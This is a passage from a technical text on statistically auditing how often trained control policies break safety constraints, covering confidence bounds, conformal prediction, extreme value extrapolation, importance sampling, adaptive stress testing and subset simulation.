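A Bayesian audit starts with a prior probability distribution for p and updates it after each episode. Belzner and Wirsing use a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k violations in n episodes, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses almost the same distribution, so the results are close. After 100 clean episodes, the Bayesian 95% bound is 2.92%, which equals the Clopper–Pearson bound after 101 clean episodes.

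Given the prior and the data, the Bayesian auditor can say that p has a 95% probability of being below 2.92%, whereas a Clopper–Pearson bound only guarantees how often the method is right over many audits. The Bayesian statement is stronger, but it depends on the prior. An optimistic developer might choose a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, which is equivalent to adding 98 clean episodes to a uniform prior. That prior gives a 99.4% probability that p is below 5% before anyone has run the policy. It may be justified if the developer has tested a very similar policy, but otherwise it assumes the conclusion.

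A uniform prior can cause the opposite problem. The procedure of Belzner and Wirsing, described earlier, stops as soon as the probability that the policy meets the requirement, or the probability that it doesn't, reaches the required confidence. Suppose the policy must be safe in at least 95% of episodes, and the required confidence is 90%. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the policy doesn't meet the requirement starts at 95% and is still 0.95², or 90.25%, after one episode without a violation. The procedure as written would therefore reject every policy after one episode, even a perfect one. Requiring a minimum number of episodes before rejection would prevent this.

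Checking repeatedly doesn't change the meaning of a Bayesian probability, which depends only on the prior and the data, but it does change how often the procedure passes a policy that is slightly too dangerous. Belzner and Wirsing want to limit the rate of false verdicts, and stopping at the first favourable result raises that rate for a policy near the threshold, just as it does with Clopper–Pearson. An auditor who promises a regulator a particular error rate should therefore simulate the whole procedure, including its stopping rule, for policies just above the threshold.

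### Bounding the next episode's worst value

All of these methods use only the number of violations. *Conformal prediction* uses the recorded values themselves, and bounds the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain how to apply it to autonomous systems. The auditor reduces each of K episodes to a single number, such as the worst value M described earlier, which is above zero exactly when the episode breaks a limit. The auditor sorts these numbers and takes the one in position

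$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up. The next episode's value is at or below that number with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 episodes and δ = 5%, this is the 96th smallest value. If the position comes out higher than K, the data are too few and the method gives no finite bound. For δ = 5%, it needs at least 19 episodes.

With δ = 1/(K + 1), the bound is the largest recorded value. If the K recorded episodes and the next one are independent and come from the same conditions, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance that the next one exceeds all the others is at most 1/(K + 1). Ties can only lower it. After 100 episodes, this chance is at most 1/101, or just under 1%.

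Suppose the largest M in 100 episodes is −0.02, so every episode stayed at least 2% inside its limits. The chance of a violation in the next episode is below 1% only on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, each with 100 new test episodes and one further episode. This average doesn't hold for every set of 100, so it can't replace the higher bound of 2.95% from Clopper–Pearson. For example, a policy with a violation probability of 3% completes 100 test episodes without a violation 4.8% of the time, and its next episode still has a 3% chance of a violation.

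The two results are consistent. When M varies continuously, the chance that a new episode exceeds the largest recorded value differs between audits, with an average of 1/(K + 1). The probability that this chance is greater than x is (1 − x)^K. With K = 100, that probability is 5% at x = 2.95%, which is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with no violations. An auditor who wants 95% confidence for the particular set of episodes collected should therefore use 2.95%.

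The conformal bound is more useful for describing severity. The auditor can apply it to an episode's highest speed, deepest intrusion into a hazard zone or total cost, without assuming a maximum or a particular distribution. If the highest total cost in 999 episodes is 18, the next episode has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, averaged over audits of this size, but the bound doesn't limit how far above 18 the cost could be.

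## Why rare violations escape a random sample

The bounds in the previous section start from a count and limit the violation probability. The reverse calculation starts from a violation probability p and gives the chance that an audit misses it. Each episode is free of violations with probability 1 − p, so n independent episodes are all free of them with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np},$$

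where the approximation holds for small p. The cumulative-cost plots described earlier show 40 episodes each. If a policy has a violation in 1% of episodes, 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of such plots will contain none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs 299 episodes. This is the same equation that gives the rule of three, so the number needed is always about 3/p.

| Violation probability | Missed by 100 episodes | Missed by 1,000 | Missed by 10,000 | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one |
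|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | almost never | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 300,000 |

The simulated humanoid discussed in the next section failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so 91% of 10,000-episode audits would have recorded no failures.

### Seeing a violation and measuring its rate

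An auditor who sees one violation knows that violations happen, but not how often. The observed rate k/n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The precision of the estimated violation rate depends on np, the expected number of violations in n episodes with violation probability p. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 violations. If p is 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about ten million episodes to reach that precision, compared with 300,000 for a good chance of seeing one violation.

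Even then, about a third of audits would be off by more than 10%, because 10% is only one standard deviation. Getting within 10% in 95% of audits takes about 38 million episodes. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026), a paper on optimisation under extreme risks, uses Chebyshev's inequality, which requires 200 million episodes for the same accuracy because it makes no assumption about the shape of the error.

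Smaller audits give estimates that are far too low or far too high. With 10,000 episodes and the same p of 1 in 100,000, 90% of audits find no violations and so give an estimate of zero. The others give an estimate of at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the true rate.

### From the test to deployment

In the audit by GS and colleagues, the Ant policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian never exceeded the per-episode budget of 100 in 10,000 episodes. The 95% upper bound on its probability of exceeding the budget in an episode is 0.03%, which is consistent with up to about 300 violations in a million deployed episodes. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each completing 100 episodes a day, would run a million episodes in ten days.

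The true number could be much lower than 300, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number is at most one per million, the auditor would need about three million episodes without a violation.

### Rare violations and the average cost

A rare violation can also account for most of the expected cost if it is severe enough. Suppose a delivery robot scrapes a wall in 10% of episodes, with a cost of 10, and injures someone in one episode in 100,000, with a cost of one million. Scrapes add 1 to the expected cost and injuries add 10, so the true mean is 11.

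About 90% of 10,000-episode audits would include no injury. Their sample means would be close to 1, with a standard error of 0.03, so the estimates would look precise. An audit with one injury would report a mean of about 101. Almost no audit of this size would report a mean near 11.

The empirical Bernstein bound is still valid here, but with a maximum cost of one million, it is about 860 after an audit that finds no injuries, which is too high to be useful.

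Tabarraei (2026) notes in *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* that infrequent failures often dominate the risk in structural engineering. Lam and Meesena consider how much weight a designer should give such events. They minimise an average loss plus γp, where p is the probability of a catastrophe, and explain that γ must be roughly 1/p for the two terms to be of similar size. If the average loss is about 1, a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 100,000 needs a weight of about 100,000 to matter as much.

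The usual benchmark costs can't reflect how much harm a rare violation would do in reality. If episode costs are capped at 1,000, a violation that happens once in 100,000 episodes adds at most 0.01 to the mean episode cost.

### Three arguments about very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before anyone audited learned policies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

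They also examined whether developers could reach the target sooner by fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. A developer who retrains a policy after each violation faces a similar slowdown, because the most common kinds of violation tend to appear first. Retraining can also introduce new kinds of violation.

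Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a},$$

where a and b describe what the observer believed before the test. An observer with no prior information has a = 1 and b = 0. The probability is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so the system has an even chance of running for as long again as it has already run. If episodes replace hours, a policy with 10,000 clean episodes has only about a 1% chance of completing the next million without a violation.

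With a = 1, the prior is equivalent to b extra hours of failure-free operation. An observer who has tested a system for only 1,000 hours needs b = 999,000 to claim an even chance that it will survive another million hours, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

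A larger fleet would finish the test sooner but would still have to drive the same number of miles. At the same speed, 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but if they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would be expected to die during the test. Testing for more common events takes much less driving. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million miles for reported crashes.

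### Faster testing and prior evidence

These results limit what failure-free testing can establish by itself. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post replying to RAND, says that Kalra and Paddock claim only that road tests are insufficient, although others have cited them as showing that testing is nearly impossible. It adds that a much safer car needs less testing. A car with a tenth of the human death rate has a 74% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, compared with 9% for a car that is only 20% safer than a human driver.

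Simulation can shorten long tests. At 1,000 episodes per second, a simulator could complete three billion in 35 days. If none contained a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be one in a billion episodes. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing faster than real time could work for slow systems, but not for flight controls that process ten inputs a second.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their argument and deny that they set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They agree that cheap computing allows much longer tests, but the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are correct. For a simulated policy, a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out an important hazard matters far more than the difference between a million episodes and a billion.

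Evidence from outside the test can also reduce the number of episodes needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object to ordinary Bayesian methods because they require a complete prior distribution, which usually contains assumptions that nobody can justify. In the simplest use of their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

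Suppose the requirement is a violation probability of at most p₀, which is less strict than ε. After n clean episodes, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on ε itself and the rest just above p₀. The confidence that the policy meets the requirement is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}.$$

For example, let p₀ be 1 in 1,000 and ε be 1 in 10,000. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the goal reaches 95% confidence in the requirement after 830 clean episodes, compared with 2,995 for the Clopper–Pearson method. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 3,270, and one who starts at 95% needs none, because 95% confidence in the goal already implies at least 95% confidence in the requirement.

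The method is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing this evidence partly from simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A developer's past record gives weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give a probability of 92%, but confirming that each of those ten systems was extremely reliable would take a very long time.

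Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed proposals for reducing road tests of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They found substantial gaps in every proposal and concluded that none could fully replace field testing.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting violations ignores how close the other episodes came to the limit. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes measures of this closeness, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles. The worst value M from earlier, which is above zero only in a violation, is another such measure. If near misses become steadily rarer as M approaches zero, an auditor can extrapolate that trend past zero and estimate the violation probability without having seen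 a violation.

*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), a study of crash risk, describes two standard approaches from extreme value theory. The first divides the data into blocks and fits a generalised extreme value distribution to the largest value in each. An episode is a natural block, with M as its largest value. The second fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold. This can use data more efficiently, but the result is sensitive to the threshold, and values recorded close together in time are not independent. Using one value of M per episode avoids this dependence if the episodes are independent of each other.

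If n_u of n episodes have M above a threshold u, which is below zero, the second approach gives

$$\Pr[M>0] \approx \frac{n_u}{n}\left(1+\kappa\,\frac{|u|}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\kappa}.$$

The scale σ measures how far values typically go beyond the threshold. The shape κ determines how quickly the tail thins out. When κ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−|u|/σ). When κ is negative, the tail has an end point, and the estimate is zero if that point is at or below the limit.

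Suppose that none of 1,000 episodes is a violation but 50 come within 10% of the limit, so u = −0.1, and that σ is 0.02. The estimate then depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape κ | Estimated violation probability |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 640 |

With 50 near misses, the standard error of κ is about 0.14, so the data can't reliably distinguish between these rows. The count alone gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 330. An auditor should report the extrapolated probability with a confidence interval, because the best estimate alone can look much more certain than it is.

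Traffic researchers use this approach because crashes are too rare to study over short periods. Their usual measure is the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept the same speed and course. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used data from self-driving cars to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

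Researchers have also applied extreme value theory to the severity of outcomes and to combinations of variables. *Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory* (Arsenault, Wang and Chapman, 2022) estimates how far a system's worst outcomes exceed its average, using fewer than 50 samples and no model of the system. *Estimating failure probabilities* (Drees and de Haan, 2011) covers failures that depend on two variables together, as when a robot is both too fast and too close to a person. It derives confidence intervals and finds that most of the error usually comes from fitting each variable's own tail.

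### When extrapolation fails

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states that the method assumes the process is smooth enough to extrapolate beyond the observed values. A trained policy may not meet this assumption. For example, if a runner earns reward for speed and incurs a cost only above a threshold speed, it may learn to run just below the threshold and slow down whenever it gets too close. Near misses would then be very common, and extrapolating from them could greatly overstate the probability of a violation.

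Extrapolation can also go wrong by many orders of magnitude. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (2018) compares two estimates of the probability that an aircraft has an accident in turbulence. Extrapolating from simulations with extreme disturbances gives 1.66 × 10⁻⁴¹. The paper's own method gives 1.66 × 10⁻²¹, which is 10²⁰ times higher. The extrapolation uses a different technique from extreme value theory, and nobody could check either figure by counting accidents. But the paper's explanation is relevant here: extreme disturbances can destabilise the aircraft's control loop, so the simulations behave differently from ordinary flight.

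The most serious failure occurs when violations and near misses have different causes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often fails because of a particular combination of events rather than a gradual rise in some measurable stress. A neural-network policy can fail in the same way. Suppose a robot usually steers around hazards with small random errors, and the tail of those errors implies one violation in ten million episodes. But in one layout out of 10,000, two hazard zones overlap, and the policy drives straight through them as if there were a gap. The true violation probability is then about 1,000 times the estimate.

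About 90% of 1,000-episode samples would contain no such layout. The near misses in those samples would accurately reflect the steering errors but provide no information about the overlapping zones. Adding more ordinary episodes would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. The auditor could test the fitted tail by predicting how many new episodes will come within 2% of the limit and then running them. This would expose a poor fit to the steering errors, but the prediction could be correct even though the policy fails whenever two zones overlap.

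## Searching for rare violations and estimating their probability

An auditor who works in a simulator can search for rare violations by choosing the values that are normally drawn at random in each episode, such as the layout, the sensor noise and the gusts of wind. Let x be all of these values, the *disturbances*, and ρ(x) their probability density under the tested conditions. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks.

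| Task | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Find any x that leads to a violation | An example |
| Most-likely failure analysis | Among all x that lead to a violation, find the one with the highest ρ(x) | An example and its likelihood |
| Failure probability estimation | Find the chance that x leads to a violation when x follows ρ | The violation probability p |

A search for a violation usually needs a score for how close an episode came to one, such as the worst value M from earlier. A simple search runs an episode, changes the disturbances slightly, runs it again and keeps the change if M has risen. It succeeds when M passes zero. To find the most likely violation, Corso and colleagues suggest then scoring episodes by likelihood instead of closeness.

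Finding a violation by search doesn't show how often violations occur. Suppose one policy violates the constraint in 1% of episodes and another in one of every ten billion. A good search might find a violation for each policy within 50 attempts. The auditor can't apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the searched episodes because they don't come from the tested conditions, so 20 violations in 50 attempts don't suggest that p is near 40%. An unsuccessful search gives no upper bound on p either, since the policy may be safe or the search may be poor.

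Some violations also reveal little about the policy. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a search can almost always find a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. They therefore look for the most likely failure. But any violation that could occur under the tested conditions refutes a claim that the policy never violates the constraint, and it gives the developer something specific to fix.

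### Importance sampling

To estimate p from chosen disturbances, the auditor must correct for the choice. Let V be the set of disturbances that lead to a violation, and let q(x) be the density from which the auditor actually samples, known as the *proposal*. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

$$p=\int_V \rho(x)\,dx=\int_V \frac{\rho(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_q\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}_V(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{\rho(x)}{q(x)},$$

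where the indicator 𝟏 is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The auditor therefore samples from q, records the weight w(x) for each violation and 0 for every other episode, and averages the records. If the proposal makes a particular disturbance 1,000 times as common as it should be, a violation from that disturbance counts as one thousandth of a violation. The average is correct over many audits as long as q is above zero wherever a violation is possible.

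For example, suppose the outcome of each episode depends only on one gust of wind. Its strength x follows a standard normal distribution, and the policy violates the constraint when x exceeds 4. The violation probability is about 3.2 in 100,000. Random sampling needs about 3.2 million episodes to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

Now let the auditor sample gusts from a normal distribution centred at 4. Half of the episodes are then violations, and the weight is

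$$w(x)=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}}=e^{8-4x}.$$

A gust of 4.1 counts as about 0.00022 of a violation, and a gust of 5 as about 0.000006. The mean square of the recorded values is e¹⁶ Pr[Z > 8], or about 5.5p², where Z is a standard normal variable. The variance of one recorded value is therefore about 4.5p². For a relative error of 10%, the auditor needs 4.5/0.1² ≈ 450 episodes, about 7,000 times fewer than with random sampling.

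Making violations even more common can make the estimate worse. If the auditor centres the gusts at 6, about 98% of episodes are violations, but the same precision takes 3,200 episodes. Most of the sampled gusts are now far above 4 and have tiny weights, so the estimate depends on the few that are only just above it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two effects in a formula for the squared relative error:

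$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right].$$

Here r is the share of sampled episodes that are violations, and D is the variance of the weights among those violations, divided by the square of their mean. With gusts centred at 4, r is 0.5 and D is about 1.75, so the bracket is 1 + 3.5 = 4.5. With gusts centred at 6, the first term is almost zero, but D rises to 31.

### When the proposal misses a region

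Suppose the policy also breaks the limit when x is below −4, because a gust from the other side is just as dangerous. The violation probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. The proposal centred at 4 produces a gust below −4 about six times in 10¹⁶ draws, so an auditor with 450 episodes will almost certainly not see one. The estimate will be about 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 10%.

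In theory, the method is still correct on average. A gust below −4 would have a weight of at least 26 billion, and over an impossibly large number of audits these weights would make up the missing half. In any audit that someone could run, the estimate is too low and looks more precise than it is. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that the weights in a finite sample can look stable because the missed region has not contributed any.

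An auditor who knows about both regions can draw half of the gusts from a normal distribution centred at 4 and half from one centred at −4, and about 450 episodes are again enough. Discovering that the second region exists is harder. One way to check is to lower the limit until random sampling can measure the probability. At a limit of 2, gusts from both sides would cause violations in 4.6% of episodes, or about 46 of 1,000 random episodes. A proposal that covers only one side would give an estimate of 2.3%, and the auditor would notice the difference. But this check can't reveal a region that only appears at the real limit, such as the overlapping hazard zones of the previous section.

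The same gap affects upper confidence bounds. If the auditor knows that every violation has x above 4, no recorded value can exceed e⁻⁸, or 0.00034. Hoeffding's inequality with 450 episodes then gives a typical 95% upper bound of 5.1 in 100,000. A random audit would need about 59,000 episodes without a violation to give the same bound. Without that knowledge, the weights have no maximum and the inequality doesn't apply. The auditor should also report the bound from the random episodes, which is looser but valid even if the proposal has missed some violations.

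### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

In a real task, the auditor doesn't know in advance where violations lie. In the DeepMind paper *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) learned from data where violations were likely, which let them use importance sampling to test deep reinforcement-learning policies. They used two simulated tasks. In Driving, a policy steers a car around a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall is a failure. In Humanoid, a policy keeps a simulated body standing from a random initial pose, and a fall is a failure. Each is equivalent to a constrained task in which a failure has a cost of 1.

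Their method trains a network to predict h(x), the probability of failure from a starting condition x. The final policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples of failure. The median Humanoid policy failed once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 episodes, about as many as training used, would contain only about three failures. Earlier versions of the policy failed much more often, and the training logs recorded the starting conditions of those failures. The researchers therefore trained the network on the last 200,000 training episodes for Humanoid and the last 150,000 for Driving. Its inputs were the starting condition, how far training had progressed and, where training added random variation to the actions, the amount of variation.

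To search for a failure, they drew 10,000 starting poses for Humanoid, or 1,000 tracks for Driving, and ran the final policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with new draws until the policy failed. Scoring a starting condition takes very little compute compared with running an episode.

The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure, as a median and range over five separately trained policies per task. It also gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three in 95% of repeated attempts.

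| Task | Method | Episodes to first failure | Episodes to estimate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Random sampling | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 11,000 |
| Driving | Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 750 |
| Humanoid | Random sampling | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 510,000 |
| Humanoid | Failure predictor | 33 (19–56) | 15,000 |

For Humanoid, this reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search restarted the final policy from poses that had caused failures during training. It needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one of the five policies, none of the old poses caused one. That policy had learned to handle those poses but not every similar one.

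The predictor saves much less when the aim is to estimate p rather than to find a single failure, only about 14-fold on Driving and 34-fold on Humanoid. Estimating p requires accounting for all failures, not just finding the easiest one.

### Why the estimator uses a square root

For estimation, Uesato and colleagues sample starting conditions in proportion to ρ(x)√h(x). The square root comes from minimising the variance. A starting condition doesn't fully determine whether the policy fails, because later noise also matters, so the mean square of the recorded values is

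$$\int \frac{\rho(x)^2\,h(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is smallest when q is proportional to ρ√h. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a starting condition x from the tested conditions.
2. Accept it with probability √h(x), or discard it and draw again.
3. Run an episode from the accepted condition, and record 1/√h(x) if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Average the records, and multiply by the average of √h over a large number of ordinary draws.

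The last step corrects for the draws that the auditor discarded, and it requires no further episodes.

Suppose one start in 1,000 is hard, with a 25% chance of failure, and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance. The overall failure probability is then 0.0251%. The procedure accepts half of the hard starts and one in 1,000 of the easy ones, so a third of the episodes it runs begin from hard starts. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 3,500 episodes, compared with 400,000 for random sampling.

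Sampling in proportion to the square root of h keeps enough episodes on easy starts to bring the variance below that of random sampling. Sampling in proportion to h itself would put nearly every episode on a hard start. The rare failure from an easy start would then have a weight of 251, and the variance would be exactly the same as for random sampling.

In practice the predictor is only an approximation. If it predicts twice the true risk everywhere, the results don't change, because the factor of two cancels in the last step. Only the relative risk of different starting conditions matters, so a predictor trained on weaker policies can still be useful.

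### If weak and strong policies fail differently

The method assumes that the final policy fails in much the same situations as its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. In the overlapping-hazard example, early versions might hit hazards mainly in narrow gaps because they steer badly. The predictor would then direct the audit to narrow gaps, while the final policy fails only where two zones overlap. The auditor would get a low estimate, as in the example of gusts from the other side.

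On both tasks, the assumption held well enough for the estimates to agree with separate random tests of 5 million episodes for Driving and 20 million for Humanoid. This is strong evidence for these two tasks, but it doesn't show whether the assumption holds elsewhere. Training a policy to avoid its common failures may leave it with unusual ones.

Uesato and colleagues suggest two safeguards. For Humanoid, they used a predictor that assigns higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data, so the audit still visits unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running random sampling alongside the targeted method, and using the random estimate if random sampling finds several failures. Running both at most doubles the resources needed.

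The method also helped choose between 50 versions of a Humanoid policy saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random sampling could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the targeted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random sampling. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

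### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely violation by choosing the disturbances at every step of an episode, whereas the failure predictor chooses only how the episode begins. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets up this search as a second reinforcement-learning problem, in which the policy under test stays frozen and a new learner controls its surroundings.

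At each step, the learner chooses a disturbance, such as a push on a cart or a change in a pedestrian's speed. The simulator applies it, lets the tested policy respond, and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a violation has occurred. The learner then receives the reward

$$R_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if a violation has occurred}\\ -\alpha-\beta\,\text{(distance from a violation)} & \text{if time has run out without one}\\ \log \rho(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

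where ρ(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the disturbance in the current state. The penalty α is large, 10,000 in the cart example, so the learner prefers any violation to none. The optional β term rewards near misses and gives the learner some guidance before it has found a violation.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the total reward ranks violations by likelihood. Suppose a violation needs either four gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or one gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the other steps add almost nothing to the total. The total rewards are then about −9.2 for the four gusts and −6.9 for the single gust. The learner receives more reward for the single gust because it is ten times as likely.

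Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They looked for encounters in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Some of the simulator's state was hidden, so the learner chose only the seed for the random-number generator at each step. It chose seeds using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. The search returns most often to branches with good results but gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried. It finishes each new branch with random choices to estimate how good the branch is.

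They also ran the new system and its predecessor in parallel and searched for encounters in which only the new one failed. An auditor could use this comparison to check whether retraining a policy has introduced new kinds of violation.

Koren and colleagues say that the most likely failure gives a bound on the likelihood of failures, since every other failure is at most as likely. That bound applies to each failure separately, not to their total probability. If the most likely violation has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in two million, the total violation probability is about 0.5%. Even the bound on single failures holds only if the learner has found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that the learner can settle on a local maximum.

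### Subset simulation and multilevel splitting

*Subset simulation* estimates p by breaking one rare event into several common ones. If an episode must pass the levels m₁ < m₂ < … < m_L on its way to a violation, then

$$p=\Pr[M>m_1]\times\Pr[M>m_2\mid M>m_1]\times\cdots\times\Pr[M>m_L\mid M>m_{L-1}],$$

where m_L is the real limit. The auditor usually sets each level so that about 10% of the current episodes pass it:

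1. Run 1,000 random episodes, sort them by M, and set the first level so that the worst 100 are above it.
2. Make slightly altered copies of the disturbances in those 100 episodes and run them. Keep a copy only if its M is still above the level and it passes an acceptance rule that preserves the natural proportions of likely and unlikely disturbances. Continue until there are 1,000 episodes above the level.
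3. Set the next level so that the worst 100 of these are above it, and repeat.
4. When the next level would be at or beyond the real limit, count the share of episodes that break the limit, and multiply all the shares together.

For the gusts that cause a violation above 4, the levels would be close to these values:

| Stage | Level | Share that pass | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
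| 2 | 2.33 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 32% | 3.2 in 100,000 |

If the episodes within each stage were independent, a relative error of 10% would take about 19,000 episodes in total. The true number is higher, because altered copies resemble their originals. A well-placed proposal needs only 450 episodes, but with this method the auditor doesn't need to know in advance where the violations are. The number of episodes also grows slowly as p falls, since a violation ten times as rare adds only one stage. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical figure of 100,000 samples for a probability of 1 in 100,000, compared with ten million for random sampling.

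*Multilevel splitting* uses the same product but copies episodes partway through. When a robot first comes within 50 centimetres of a hazard, for example, the simulator saves its state and starts several continuations with new random values. It therefore runs more continuations of the episodes that get closest to a violation. This doesn't work if the policy always takes its mean action and the simulator adds no noise after the start, because every continuation will be identical. Subset simulation still works in that case because it can alter the layout or the starting state.

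Both methods depend on the score. For a policy with a cost budget, the episode cost is an obvious choice, with levels at 5, 10 and 18 on the way to 25. This works if costs are spread out. If nearly every episode has a cost of 0 and a few have a cost of 400, there are no intermediate episodes to copy, and the distance to the nearest hazard may be a better score. No score helps if violations happen without warning. Uesato and colleagues rejected subset simulation because their failure signal was binary. In Humanoid, the lowest height of the head could perhaps have served as a score, but it would give few useful levels if the body stands steadily until it falls.

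The copies can also miss some ways of violating the constraint. If all 100 survivors of the first stage came close to a violation by drifting left, their altered copies will mostly drift left too.

### Proposals that respond to the state

Importance sampling becomes harder when disturbances occur at every step, because the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\rho(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}.$$

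Small changes to the disturbances compound over an episode. If the auditor shifts a normal disturbance by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of 1,000 steps, the mean square of the importance weights is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times the square of their mean, so a few episodes dominate the estimate.

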